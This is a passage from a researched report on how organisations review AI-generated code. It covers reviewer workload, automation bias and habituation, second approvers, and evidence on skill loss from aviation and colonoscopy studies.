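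Part of the explanation may be that commits are an unreliable measure of output. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) point out in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* that one developer may commit often in small steps while another saves the same work for a single commit. Core developers in the Tilburg study did not open measurably fewer pull requests, so some may have been doing similar work in fewer commits.

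The researchers couldn't see who used Copilot, so the study measures the effect of working in an endorsed language. Anything else that affected Python and TypeScript projects in those months, but not Java and C++ ones, would also show up in the results. The researchers checked that rework had followed similar trends in the two groups before the preview, but they don't report the same check for individual developers' reviews and commits.

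The size of the 2021 effect is a poor guide to the effect of today's agents. A developer using the Copilot preview still had to assemble and submit each change, whereas an agent can write a whole pull request. Copilot raised the number of pull requests by 4.3%, while the number tripled at the company that He and colleagues studied. The direction of the effect may also differ among paid staff, since seniors at that company wrote more code with AI rather than less. Adopting AI raised output there by 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for seniors and 39% for the staff engineers above them, though the differences between these groups were not statistically significant.

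Open-source projects may still follow the pattern in the Tilburg study, because anyone can submit code and a few people decide what to merge. Cynthia and colleagues studied 9,427 agent-authored pull requests from 2025 and found that less experienced developers were more likely to merge them without running automated checks. That leaves more problems for the project's experts to find later. The Tilburg study is a useful warning that a tool can raise a project's total output while its most experienced people write less, but employers can't use it to work out how many review hours to budget.

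### What reviewers at one large company report

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, choosing most of them for their heavy review loads. They then surveyed a random sample of people at the company who had recently commented on code, and received 2,590 usable responses in July and August 2026, a response rate of 9%. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews, consistent with the eight hours in the queue example.

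Among survey respondents who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived, 56% said keeping up with the volume had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. The survey also covered how often particular problems occurred and whether they had become more common.

| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
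| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Reviewing affected other work | 28% | 32% | 21% |

Reviewing had also become more tiring. More respondents agreed than disagreed that it drained them more than before (56% to 24%), and that they had less patience and focus for it (53% to 19%). Some of the pressure came from authors. One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

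These are recollections from one company, and overloaded reviewers may have been more willing to respond or too busy to do so. Only about 240 to 320 people answered each question comparing the present with earlier years. But far more respondents said that missing context had become rarer than said it had become more common, so they weren't simply complaining about everything. The survey by Rahman and colleagues also found an increase in volume, with 77.8% of its respondents having more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects.

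Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much respondents used AI for review or saw its comments, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up with review. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty. The researchers suggest that heavy volume leads people to adopt AI review, and one interviewee had built a review agent for that reason. Only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, so the survey could not compare users with people who had never encountered it.

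Yet 68% of respondents said that AI had made their reviewing faster, and only 11% said slower. The queue shows how both results can be true. If AI cuts the average review from 30 minutes to 25, the four seniors can handle about 77 changes a week instead of 64. But if authors use the same tools to submit 72 changes a week instead of 60, the seniors are hardly better off, and the mean time to approval falls only from 10 working hours to just over 8.

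### Reducing the load, and who pays for it

When a queue is near capacity, modest adjustments can greatly shorten the wait. The table starts from 60 changes a week and applies one adjustment at a time. The savings are hypothetical, and an organisation would have to measure its own.

| Change | Capacity a week | Arrivals a week | Mean time to approval | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 60 | 10 hours | Authors, who wait |
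| Limit submissions to 52 | 64 | 52 | 3.3 hours | Authors and users whose changes are postponed |
| Better preparation by authors saves 5 minutes a review | 77 | 60 | 2.4 hours | Authors |
| Software approves 10 trivial changes | 64 | 50 | 2.9 hours | Tool maintainers, and users if the software is wrong |
| AI pre-review saves 3 minutes a review | 71 | 60 | 3.6 hours | The employer, and authors who deal with the comments |
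| Each senior reviews for one more hour | 72 | 60 | 3.3 hours | The employer, and the seniors' other work |

Even with a fifth senior and 25-minute reviews, capacity would rise only to 96, well short of the 270 approvals the rule requires. An organisation in that position has to narrow what needs senior approval before anything else will help.

Limiting volume is the most certain remedy because it directly controls how much work reaches reviewers. Meta does this for some of its automated code changes, with a daily cap for each type of task. When people submit the changes, a cap makes the work wait before submission instead of after, so the author's team can decide which changes matter most. This is better than making an approver guess, but the team still loses some of the speed it bought AI tools for. If managers allocate submission slots by rank, juniors will lose the most slots and the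 feedback they would have received.

Limits on the size of a change make it easier for an approver to follow and to finish in one sitting, though they don't reduce the total reading if the author just splits a large change into six. An approver who reviews the pieces separately may also miss an error that depends on two of them. In the online shop, one pull request might add the payment retry and another might shorten how long the shop waits for an answer. Each looks reasonable alone, but together they cause the shop to charge more customers twice. Authors should therefore split work into parts that make sense on their own, and link the parts that affect each other.

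Authors can also do more of the preparation. Newman and colleagues had respondents choose the two most helpful remedies from a list. Among the 14 remedies other than AI review, the most common choice was expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it (27%), followed by giving reviewers more context about the author's intent (26%). For the retry, the author could state what happens if the payment company's answer arrives late, and include a test that shows it. That might take her fifteen minutes, and it would save the approver from working out the case from scratch.

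This gives the extra work to the person who saved time by using AI, which seems fair and efficient. It fails if the author has the AI write the explanation and doesn't read it. In the same survey, 49% said authors had become more likely to be unable to explain a change, and 26% said less likely. An approver should be able to send a change back unread if its author can't answer a basic question about it. Otherwise the duty to explain leads to longer descriptions and may give approvers more to read.

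Automated checks take little work per change once someone has built them, and they can remove the need for some human reviews. At Meta, the RADAR system approves low-risk changes without a human reviewer. It applies fixed exclusions, a statistical risk score and an AI review, and sends a change to a person if any of these flags a concern. It had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 by the time Adams and colleagues wrote. Engineers reversed these changes at a third of the rate of others, and production incidents were a fiftieth as common. But RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so both rates should be lower whoever reviews them, and the figures don't show what human reviewers would have caught.

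In the paper's example, a risk score set to flag 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If the company with 500 changes a week used this score to decide what seniors see, the seniors would review 50 a week, and the mean wait would be about 3 hours. The other 40% of incident-causing changes would skip senior review, and customers would suffer the consequences. For critical systems, it is safer to waive approval only for changes that software can prove are harmless, such as corrections to comments in the code.

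AI pre-review can also be useful, but its value depends on who has to read the comments. Among respondents to the Newman survey who answered questions about AI review, 54% said it missed important issues at least half the time, 53% said its comments were too long or complex at least half the time, and 28% said the comments were often difficult or slow to verify. If the AI posts its comments when the approver opens the change, she has to check both the code and the comments. If the author runs it first and resolves what it finds, she gets a cleaner change, while the author does most of the extra work and the employer pays for the tool. The approver still has to check the late-answer case herself, even if an AI reviewer passed it.

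The remaining remedy is to pay for more review time. In the survey, 31% of respondents had seen their organisation assign more people or hours, but only 11% put this among the two most helpful remedies. The same share chose limits on size, although only 18% had seen them in use. The low rating for extra review time may mean that the added hours quickly fill up with more submissions. It may also mean that managers announce review time without taking anything else off people's schedules, so seniors have to review in the evenings or spend less time on their own coding.

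Careful review and code generation are both expensive, so an employer that budgets only for the tools underestimates the cost of AI-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026. If a senior's hour costs $100, the same money would buy more than eight hours of review a month for every developer.

The rule should also state what happens when the line gets too long. With submissions limited to 52 a week, the model predicts that an average of about four changes will be waiting or under review, and that the number will be at least 15 less than 5% of the time. A line of 15 would therefore be a good sign that volume or review times had risen, and the manager responsible for the rule should then have to cut submissions or add review hours. If nobody has to do either, the approvers will probably clear the line by spending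 less time on each change.

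## Keeping approvers attentive to work that is usually right

An approver with enough time can still miss errors, because nearly everything she reads is fine. In the earlier example, four seniors review 60 critical changes a week, three of which contain a harmful error. Each senior reads about 15 changes a week but sees only about three harmful ones a month, so she would be right 95% of the time if she approved everything unread.

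### Why reliable work gets less attention

People tend to miss things that rarely appear, even when their job is to find them. Only three to five breast screening cases in a thousand involve a cancer, and a baggage screener may go months without seeing a real weapon. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, imitated this kind of search by asking volunteers to find the letter E in noisy images, with nine targets in every 80 images. People working alone found only about 40% of the targets, although several participants found each one. Cymek attributes the misses to the rarity of the targets and the mild time pressure, but the experiment did not test common targets for comparison.

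Having other work to do at the same time makes the problem worse. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. For some, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

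After about 20 minutes, people with a routine whose reliability was constant detected far fewer of its failures than people with one whose reliability changed. But when watching the system was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability changed. So participants became complacent only when the automation was steady and they had other work to do. A senior engineer who reviews changes between meetings, with her own code open in another window, is in much the same position.

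The third cause is learned trust. Each time an approver checks carefully and finds nothing, she has a little less reason to check carefully next time. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested this with 42 students who looked for defects on images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others received images on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects it found. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the task and then missed five. The students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while those working alone found 4.2.

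Both groups had uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards and taken their time. The researchers think the students with the robot looked at everything but took in less of it. A manager therefore can't tell whether an approver is paying attention from how long she keeps a change open or how far she scrolls.

Inattention can lead to two kinds of mistake, which *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* calls errors of omission and commission. A person makes an omission error when she fails to act because the automation gave no warning. An approver would make one if an AI reviewer passed the payment retry without comment and she never considered a late answer. A person makes a commission error when she follows wrong advice from the automation, as the approver would if she agreed to the AI reviewer's recommendation to add the retry to a payment that the shop must not send twice.

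### How much seniority protects

The same review found that experts are susceptible too, but it didn't settle how much experience helps. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that guides what doctors do next. Each scan came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

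| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right, so anyone who looked only at those cases would have thought that experience hardly mattered. But the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones when the suggestions were wrong. Even they, with over 15 years' experience on average, gave the wrong category more than half the time in those cases, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study.

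The experimenters chose the suggestions and presented them as AI advice, so the result is about readers, not the accuracy of any AI model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures to practice because the experimenters made the advice wrong far more often than a hospital would accept from a real tool. The 45.5% is a rough estimate because it comes from only five very experienced readers.

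The study is good evidence that people with long experience are still vulnerable to wrong suggestions, but 45% isn't the rate at which seniors catch errors either. A radiologist who noticed that the suggestion was wrong but chose another wrong category would count as incorrect. And since everyone had a suggestion for every scan, the gap between the two columns includes whatever help the correct suggestions gave.

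Two later studies suggest that experience offers more protection against a system's mistakes. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used commercial software that looks for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in brain scans. Nine radiologists read the same 20 scans with and without it, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at these places in 63% of readings without the software, but in only 23% with it. Among very experienced readers, the share was 63% both times.

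The study had only three readers in each group. It also tested how readers respond to false alarms, whereas an approver of code mostly has to find faults that nobody has marked. The readers' comments are less reassuring about unmarked faults, since many assumed that the software was built to miss very little and worried little about what it might have missed.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents, wrong AI estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases. More advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, were as accurate as before. The rotation, rather than their years of training, may have protected them, which would support choosing approvers for their knowledge of a system. But the advanced residents had both the rotation and more years of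 training, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

Seniority probably helps, so an organisation that has to choose between a senior and a novice should choose the senior. But it shouldn't assume that she will notice a wrong answer just because she could have worked out the right one.

A rule can also push experienced people towards the AI's answer. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel obliged to follow up the software's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. An approver may feel similar pressure if her managers ask why she overruled the AI reviewer but never why she agreed with it. The rule should require the same explanation whether she agrees with the AI or overrules it.

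### Seven months of reviewing AI agents' code

Most of these experiments lasted a session or two, whereas approvers work with the same tools for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews submitted over about seven months in 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on public GitHub projects. The researchers put each person's reviews in order, divided them into tenths and pooled the results.

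| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Reviewers approved more and commented less, with inline comments falling by 22%. Even in the last tenth, though, about half of the reviews neither approved the change nor formally asked for revisions. Yu and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews and found that 52% of reviewers had become more likely to approve, 28% had become less likely, and the rest hadn't changed.

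To check whether reviewers had become more lenient about all code, Yu and colleagues collected reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' changes 30.7% of the time and human-written changes 37.8% of the time. By June the rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' changes was about ten points higher. So the leniency seems to be specific to AI agents. The comparison is by calendar month because too few people had reviewed enough of both kinds for the researchers to follow individuals.

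A harder objection is that the agents got better. All four main agents in the data received updates during 2025, and it is sensible for a reviewer to approve more of an improving agent's work. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, meaning that reviewers inspect less carefully after many good experiences. Their evidence is that the people whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, whereas people who merely trusted the agents more should have kept inspecting as closely as before.

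That argument is weaker than it looks, because better agents would also lead to more approvals with fewer comments. A careful reviewer has less to comment on when a change has fewer faults.

The timing is better evidence. In a model that included both the calendar date and the number of agent pull requests a person had already reviewed, the number predicted approval and the date added almost nothing. Agents are updated on particular dates, so if the updates had affected approval, the date should have helped predict it. The agents' changes hadn't become smaller either, which rules out one simple reason they might have become easier to approve.

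This still leaves a gap, because reviewers on these projects often steer the agent themselves, as Duma and colleagues found in GitHub data. Reviewers may learn to give the agent clearer tasks, in which case the code would improve with their experience rather than with the date.

The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of people's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. This includes the time a change spends waiting, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers read more carefully. A growing backlog would explain it, and would also give reviewers a reason to comment less.

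Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, so their study can't show whether more errors escaped. Suppose the agents' harmful-error rate fell from 10% to 5% while the reviewers' detection rate fell from 80% to 60%. Two errors in every hundred changes would escape in both periods. The lower detection rate would have done no harm so far, but more errors would escape once the agents started work on a system that they understood less well. To find out how well its reviewers catch errors, an organisation has to compare their approvals with the errors that got through, or with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in the queue as a test.

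### What a second approver adds

Adding a second approver guards against an inattentive first one only if the second checks the work herself. In the earlier calculation, two approvers who each caught 80% of errors independently let only 4% through (0.2 × 0.2). If the second instead sees the first's approval and simply follows it, she catches none of the errors the first missed. Then 20% get through, the same as with one approver, although the company pays for twice as many reviews.

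This assumes the first approver is as careful as she would be alone. Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort on a shared task than on one's own. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) tested for it with 36 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants had two tasks of their own and also had to check an automated process against the raw data. Those solely responsible for the checking fully checked 112 of the 144 cases on average, compared with 85 for those who believed a partner was checking the same cases. Together, pairs covered 125 cases, which wasn't significantly more than one person managed alone.

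The automation never failed in that experiment. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments with a similar design that also measured how many failures people found. Participants who shared the checking with a partner and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. The experimenters told another group of pairs to expect feedback on their individual performance. These participants checked about as carefully as people working alone, so the pairs did better than individuals.

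An approver who catches 80% of errors alone would catch 60% if sharing the work made them find 25% fewer. With two such approvers, 16% of errors (0.4 × 0.4) would get past both if their misses were unrelated, compared with 20% for one careful approver working alone. If the second caught only half of what the first missed, 20% would get past both, and the two would catch no more errors than one working alone.

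Pairs do better when checking is their only task, as it was in Cymek's letter-search experiments. Pairs who worked one after the other without seeing each other's answers found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. In a separate experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from the first inspector. They spent less time on each image than first inspectors did (7.0 seconds against 8.9), but the pairs still found 67% of the targets in the final quarter, compared with 36% for people working alone.

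Cymek also describes an earlier chemical-plant study that had a different result. People who had other tasks to do and saw the results of a reliable first checker checked much less themselves and missed more defects.

So the two-person rule is worthwhile only if both approvers have time set aside for the review and each knows that the organisation will look at her own record of missed errors. It also helps to give them different questions, because people loaf more when they think their work duplicates someone else's. For the retry, one approver could certify that a late answer can't cause a second charge, while the other certifies that the shop records the order only once. Neither can then assume that her colleague has covered her part.

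### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An approver can also protect her judgement by forming her own answer before she sees the AI's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of AI assistance in radiology, some participants had to record a provisional answer before they saw the AI's. They were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

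Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice makes people more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises several studies comparing this with seeing the advice first. Judging first reduced reliance on wrong advice, but experts who did so also made less use of advice from an AI more accurate than they were. One comparison found no significant difference in accuracy. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

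*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, cites evidence that making people commit to an answer, or temporarily withholding information from them, works better than explanations in one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent, in which three interventions of this kind failed to reduce bias.

For a sign-off rule, the tradeoff is often still worthwhile. If an approver wrongly doubts a sound change, the author loses a few hours, but a faulty change to the payment code that the approver wrongly trusts may charge thousands of customers twice. This favours having approvers judge first on critical systems and skip that step elsewhere.

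Code poses a practical difficulty because the change an approver has to judge is itself the AI's answer. But she can read the request first and write down what any good solution must handle. For the checkout fault, she might write, "What if the payment company took the money and only its reply was late?" She then looks for the answer in the code, and reads the agent's description and any AI review comments last. This adapts methods that researchers tested on diagnoses and risk judgements, and it may work less well on code.

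Judging first also takes time. If the notes add five minutes to a 30-minute review, the four seniors' capacity falls from 64 changes a week to about 55. At 48 changes a week, the mean time to approval in the queue model rises from 2.5 working hours to almost 6. At 60 changes a week, the seniors couldn't keep up. An organisation that wants approvers to judge first has to cut the volume of changes or add review hours before it starts.

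Explanations from the AI are easier to provide, but the evidence for them is weaker. The possible safeguards in RSNA's release include showing the system's confidence and teaching users how it reasons. But *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A paragraph from the agent about why the retry is safe doesn't meet that condition, because the approver would have to trace the code to verify it. A test that delays the payment company's response and counts the charges would let her check in seconds.

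### Session limits, rotation and flags

Some evidence supports limiting session length, but no study here gives a number to use in a rule. The 20 minutes in the 1993 experiment came from people watching a display while they flew an aircraft. In the queue example, a careful review of one change takes 30 minutes, so a 20-minute limit would interrupt nearly every review. In Cymek's blinded experiment, people searched images for roughly 40 minutes. Their time per image fell from 8.8 seconds in the first quarter of the task to 6.9 in the last, but the number of targets they found didn't fall significantly. In the 48-minute chemical-plant experiment, people who worked alone checked slightly more as time went on.

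Removing competing work is the better-supported measure, because participants in the 1993 experiment monitored efficiently when they had nothing else to do. An approver could review in two or three fixed periods a week, with no meetings and her messages switched off. Authors would wait longer for an answer, so urgent fixes would need someone on call. A break after an hour or so is also sensible, though these experiments didn't establish that it helps.

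Yu and colleagues recommend rotation, so that no person reviews too large a share of the agents' work. They didn't test it, and judging by their data, it would probably have to be drastic. The average reviewer's approval rate rose by six points between the first and second halves of their reviews, even though half of the reviewers had submitted no more than 17. Each of the four seniors would pass that number in her second week, and sharing the work among eight people would only delay this until the third.

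It is also unclear whether a few weeks away from reviewing would restore an approver's attention. Rotation might still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as giving approvers time to write code and keep up their skills. But the reviewers who rotate in should know the system, because even an attentive reviewer who doesn't know the payment code is likely to miss the double charge.

Another of Yu and colleagues' untested suggestions is to flag long runs of approvals for a second look. A run is easy to detect but hard to interpret. Suppose that 5% of changes are harmful and that approvers refuse only the harmful changes they catch. A senior who catches 80% of them refuses 4% of all changes, and one who catches 40% refuses 2%. The chance that a given series of reviews contains no refusal is then:

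| Reviews in a row | Time at 15 a week | Catches 80% | Catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | just over 3 weeks | 13% | 36% |
| 100 | nearly 7 weeks | 2% | 13% |

A flag at 50 would often pick out the careful senior. Raising the threshold to 100 would make that rare, but the flag would then miss the inattentive senior most of the time. An approver who knows about the flag can also end any run by asking the author to rename a variable. Flags are therefore a poor basis for judging individuals, and are more useful for choosing which approved changes a colleague should review as well. The organisation can then tell the approver what the colleague found. This would give her the individual feedback that kept people checking in the 2018 experiments, provided the colleague doesn't assume she checked the changes properly.

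## Maintaining the approvers' own skill

An attentive approver can still miss an error if lack of practice has cost her the skill to recognise it.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants. Automation leaves the operator to check that the system works, and to take over or call someone more experienced when it doesn't. Taking over requires skills that the operator once practised all day and now hardly uses. Physical control becomes clumsy without practice, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people recall quickly only what they use often, and they build it up by acting and seeing whether it worked. Yet the operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong, and she then needs more skill than usual.

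Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She included training for supervisors, since calling one in helps little if they are out of practice too. Under a sign-off rule, the approver has the supervisor's role.

The paper is mostly argument. Code review also differs from running a plant, since an approver usually has hours to decide and reads code all day, whereas a plant operator may watch dials that hardly move. The loss of physical skill therefore matters little here. The loss of knowledge matters more, and that loss depends on whether reviewing AI work counts as practice.

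Reviewing exercises some of the skills an approver needs, such as reading code and following its logic. But she doesn't have to start from a bare request, choose between designs or find the cause of an unexplained failure. She also gets less feedback. If she writes faulty retry logic, a test may fail within minutes, but if she approves it, she may not hear about the fault until weeks later, if ever. Reviewing is therefore a weak form of practice on Bainbridge's account of how knowledge develops.

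### What airline pilots keep and lose

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, so they provide the best available evidence on whether approvers keep their own skills. In 1971, Mengelkoch and two colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The trainees had kept most of their skill at scanning instruments and handling the controls. But their thinking skills, such as recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations, had deteriorated significantly.

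Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether long use of automation has a similar effect on pilots who never stop flying. They put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation.

The 16 pilots could still fly by hand. During arrival, with the autopilot and its guidance display off, they left the assigned course on 1 of 48 occasions and the assigned altitude on 5. Only two said they ever practised flying this way.

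They did much worse at navigating without the flight computer, which none of them practised. Only one pilot finished without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point at which a pilot who can't see the runway must abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. When an altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five never checked the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. The equivalent in code review is an approver who finds the retry odd but doesn't trace what happens when the payment company answers late.

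Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they couldn't measure how much anyone's skills had declined. Hand-flying skill may also fade more than their results suggest. A paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, cites a 2016 study in which first officers on the Airbus A340, a long-haul aircraft, generally had more difficulty than those on the smaller A320.

The experiment also tested whether supervising counts as practice. The researchers expected pilots who followed the computer's work closely to keep their navigation skills, so roughly every two minutes they asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. That fits the idea that active supervision preserves skill. But the researchers measured mind-wandering during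 the test itself, so the errors may have come from distraction that day rather than from years of inattentive supervision.

Reviewing therefore probably counts as practice only if the approver does the thinking herself. Before reading the code, she could write down what a good solution must handle, as the previous section recommended. This would also exercise her judgement, much more than following the agent's explanation line by line would.

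A later paper, *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail about which thinking skills fade, though it studied time away from flying rather than automation. It compared eight pilots with recent experience, eight who had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier and eight who had been away for 12 to 24 months. Skill at collecting information, combining it and making estimates seemed to fade more than skill at predicting, planning and communicating. Knowledge of how the automated systems worked also faded, while knowledge of basic flight principles and of local terrain and traffic held up.

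Some weaknesses were unrelated to time away. Half of the 24 pilots, spread across the groups, had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern. The ranking of skills is tentative because each group had only eight people, but for an approver it suggests giving priority to collecting and combining evidence from several parts of a system, which is how she would find the double charge.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

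Colonoscopy provides a more direct test of AI's effect on experts. A doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the tool's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, while staff were getting used to the tool. All 19 endoscopists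 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years' experience.

Of the 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, 795 took place before AI was introduced and 648 after. The detection rate (the share of patients with a finding) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The results differed greatly between centres.

| Centre | Detection rate before AI | Detection rate without AI, after its introduction |
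|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| All | 28.4% | 22.4% |

In a before-and-after comparison, the effects of anything else that changed at the same time are counted as effects of AI. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. But the researchers didn't know why doctors had referred 37% of the patients, so they couldn't fully adjust for differences in risk.

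The workload changed much more. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Endoscopists may have hurried, but the study did not record how long they spent looking.

Chance may also have contributed to the drop. Centre 3 started with an unusually high rate, and unusually high rates tend to fall anyway. Without that centre, the overall rate falls from 24.7% to 20.2%, and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

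Another reason for doubt is that detection was also lower in the second period when doctors used AI. The rate was 25.3%, compared with 28.4% in the first period, although the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. But if the patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were rushed, the rate would have fallen both with and without AI.

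If AI did cause the fall, three months seems a short time for people with decades of experience to forget how to find an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists had come to rely on the tool and were less motivated and focused without it. That would be a change of habit, which might reverse faster than a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the result a "signal", its label for findings that rest on a single study or on a design open to other explanations.

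### The Norwegian trial

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) planned their comparison in advance. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each period. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which is easier to record than the adenoma rate because it doesn't require laboratory results.

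| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group found more polyps while they had AI, but they kept no significant gain afterwards. The 36.3% is misleading because the three people with the lowest rates at the start did few colonoscopies in the last period. When the analysis adjusts for differences between individuals, the group's rates in the first and last periods are almost the same. The experienced group showed no significant change at any stage. Three of its six members ended with higher rates than they started with, and the other three ended with lower rates.

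In both studies, experienced endoscopists found no more with AI than they had before it arrived. The studies conflict on what happened to their unaided work. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. They suggest that AI may cause a loss in unaided performance that disappears after AI is removed.

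The trial couldn't detect a loss of unaided skill, because participants never alternated between working with and without AI. The paper also describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection didn't decline after AI came into use, although natural improvement over the three years may have hidden some loss.

The studies' different measures may also explain part of the conflict. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian trial excluded polyps under 5 mm. If the Polish endoscopists missed mainly small growths, the Norwegian measure wouldn't have shown the same change. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy in Poland stayed the same, which supports this explanation.

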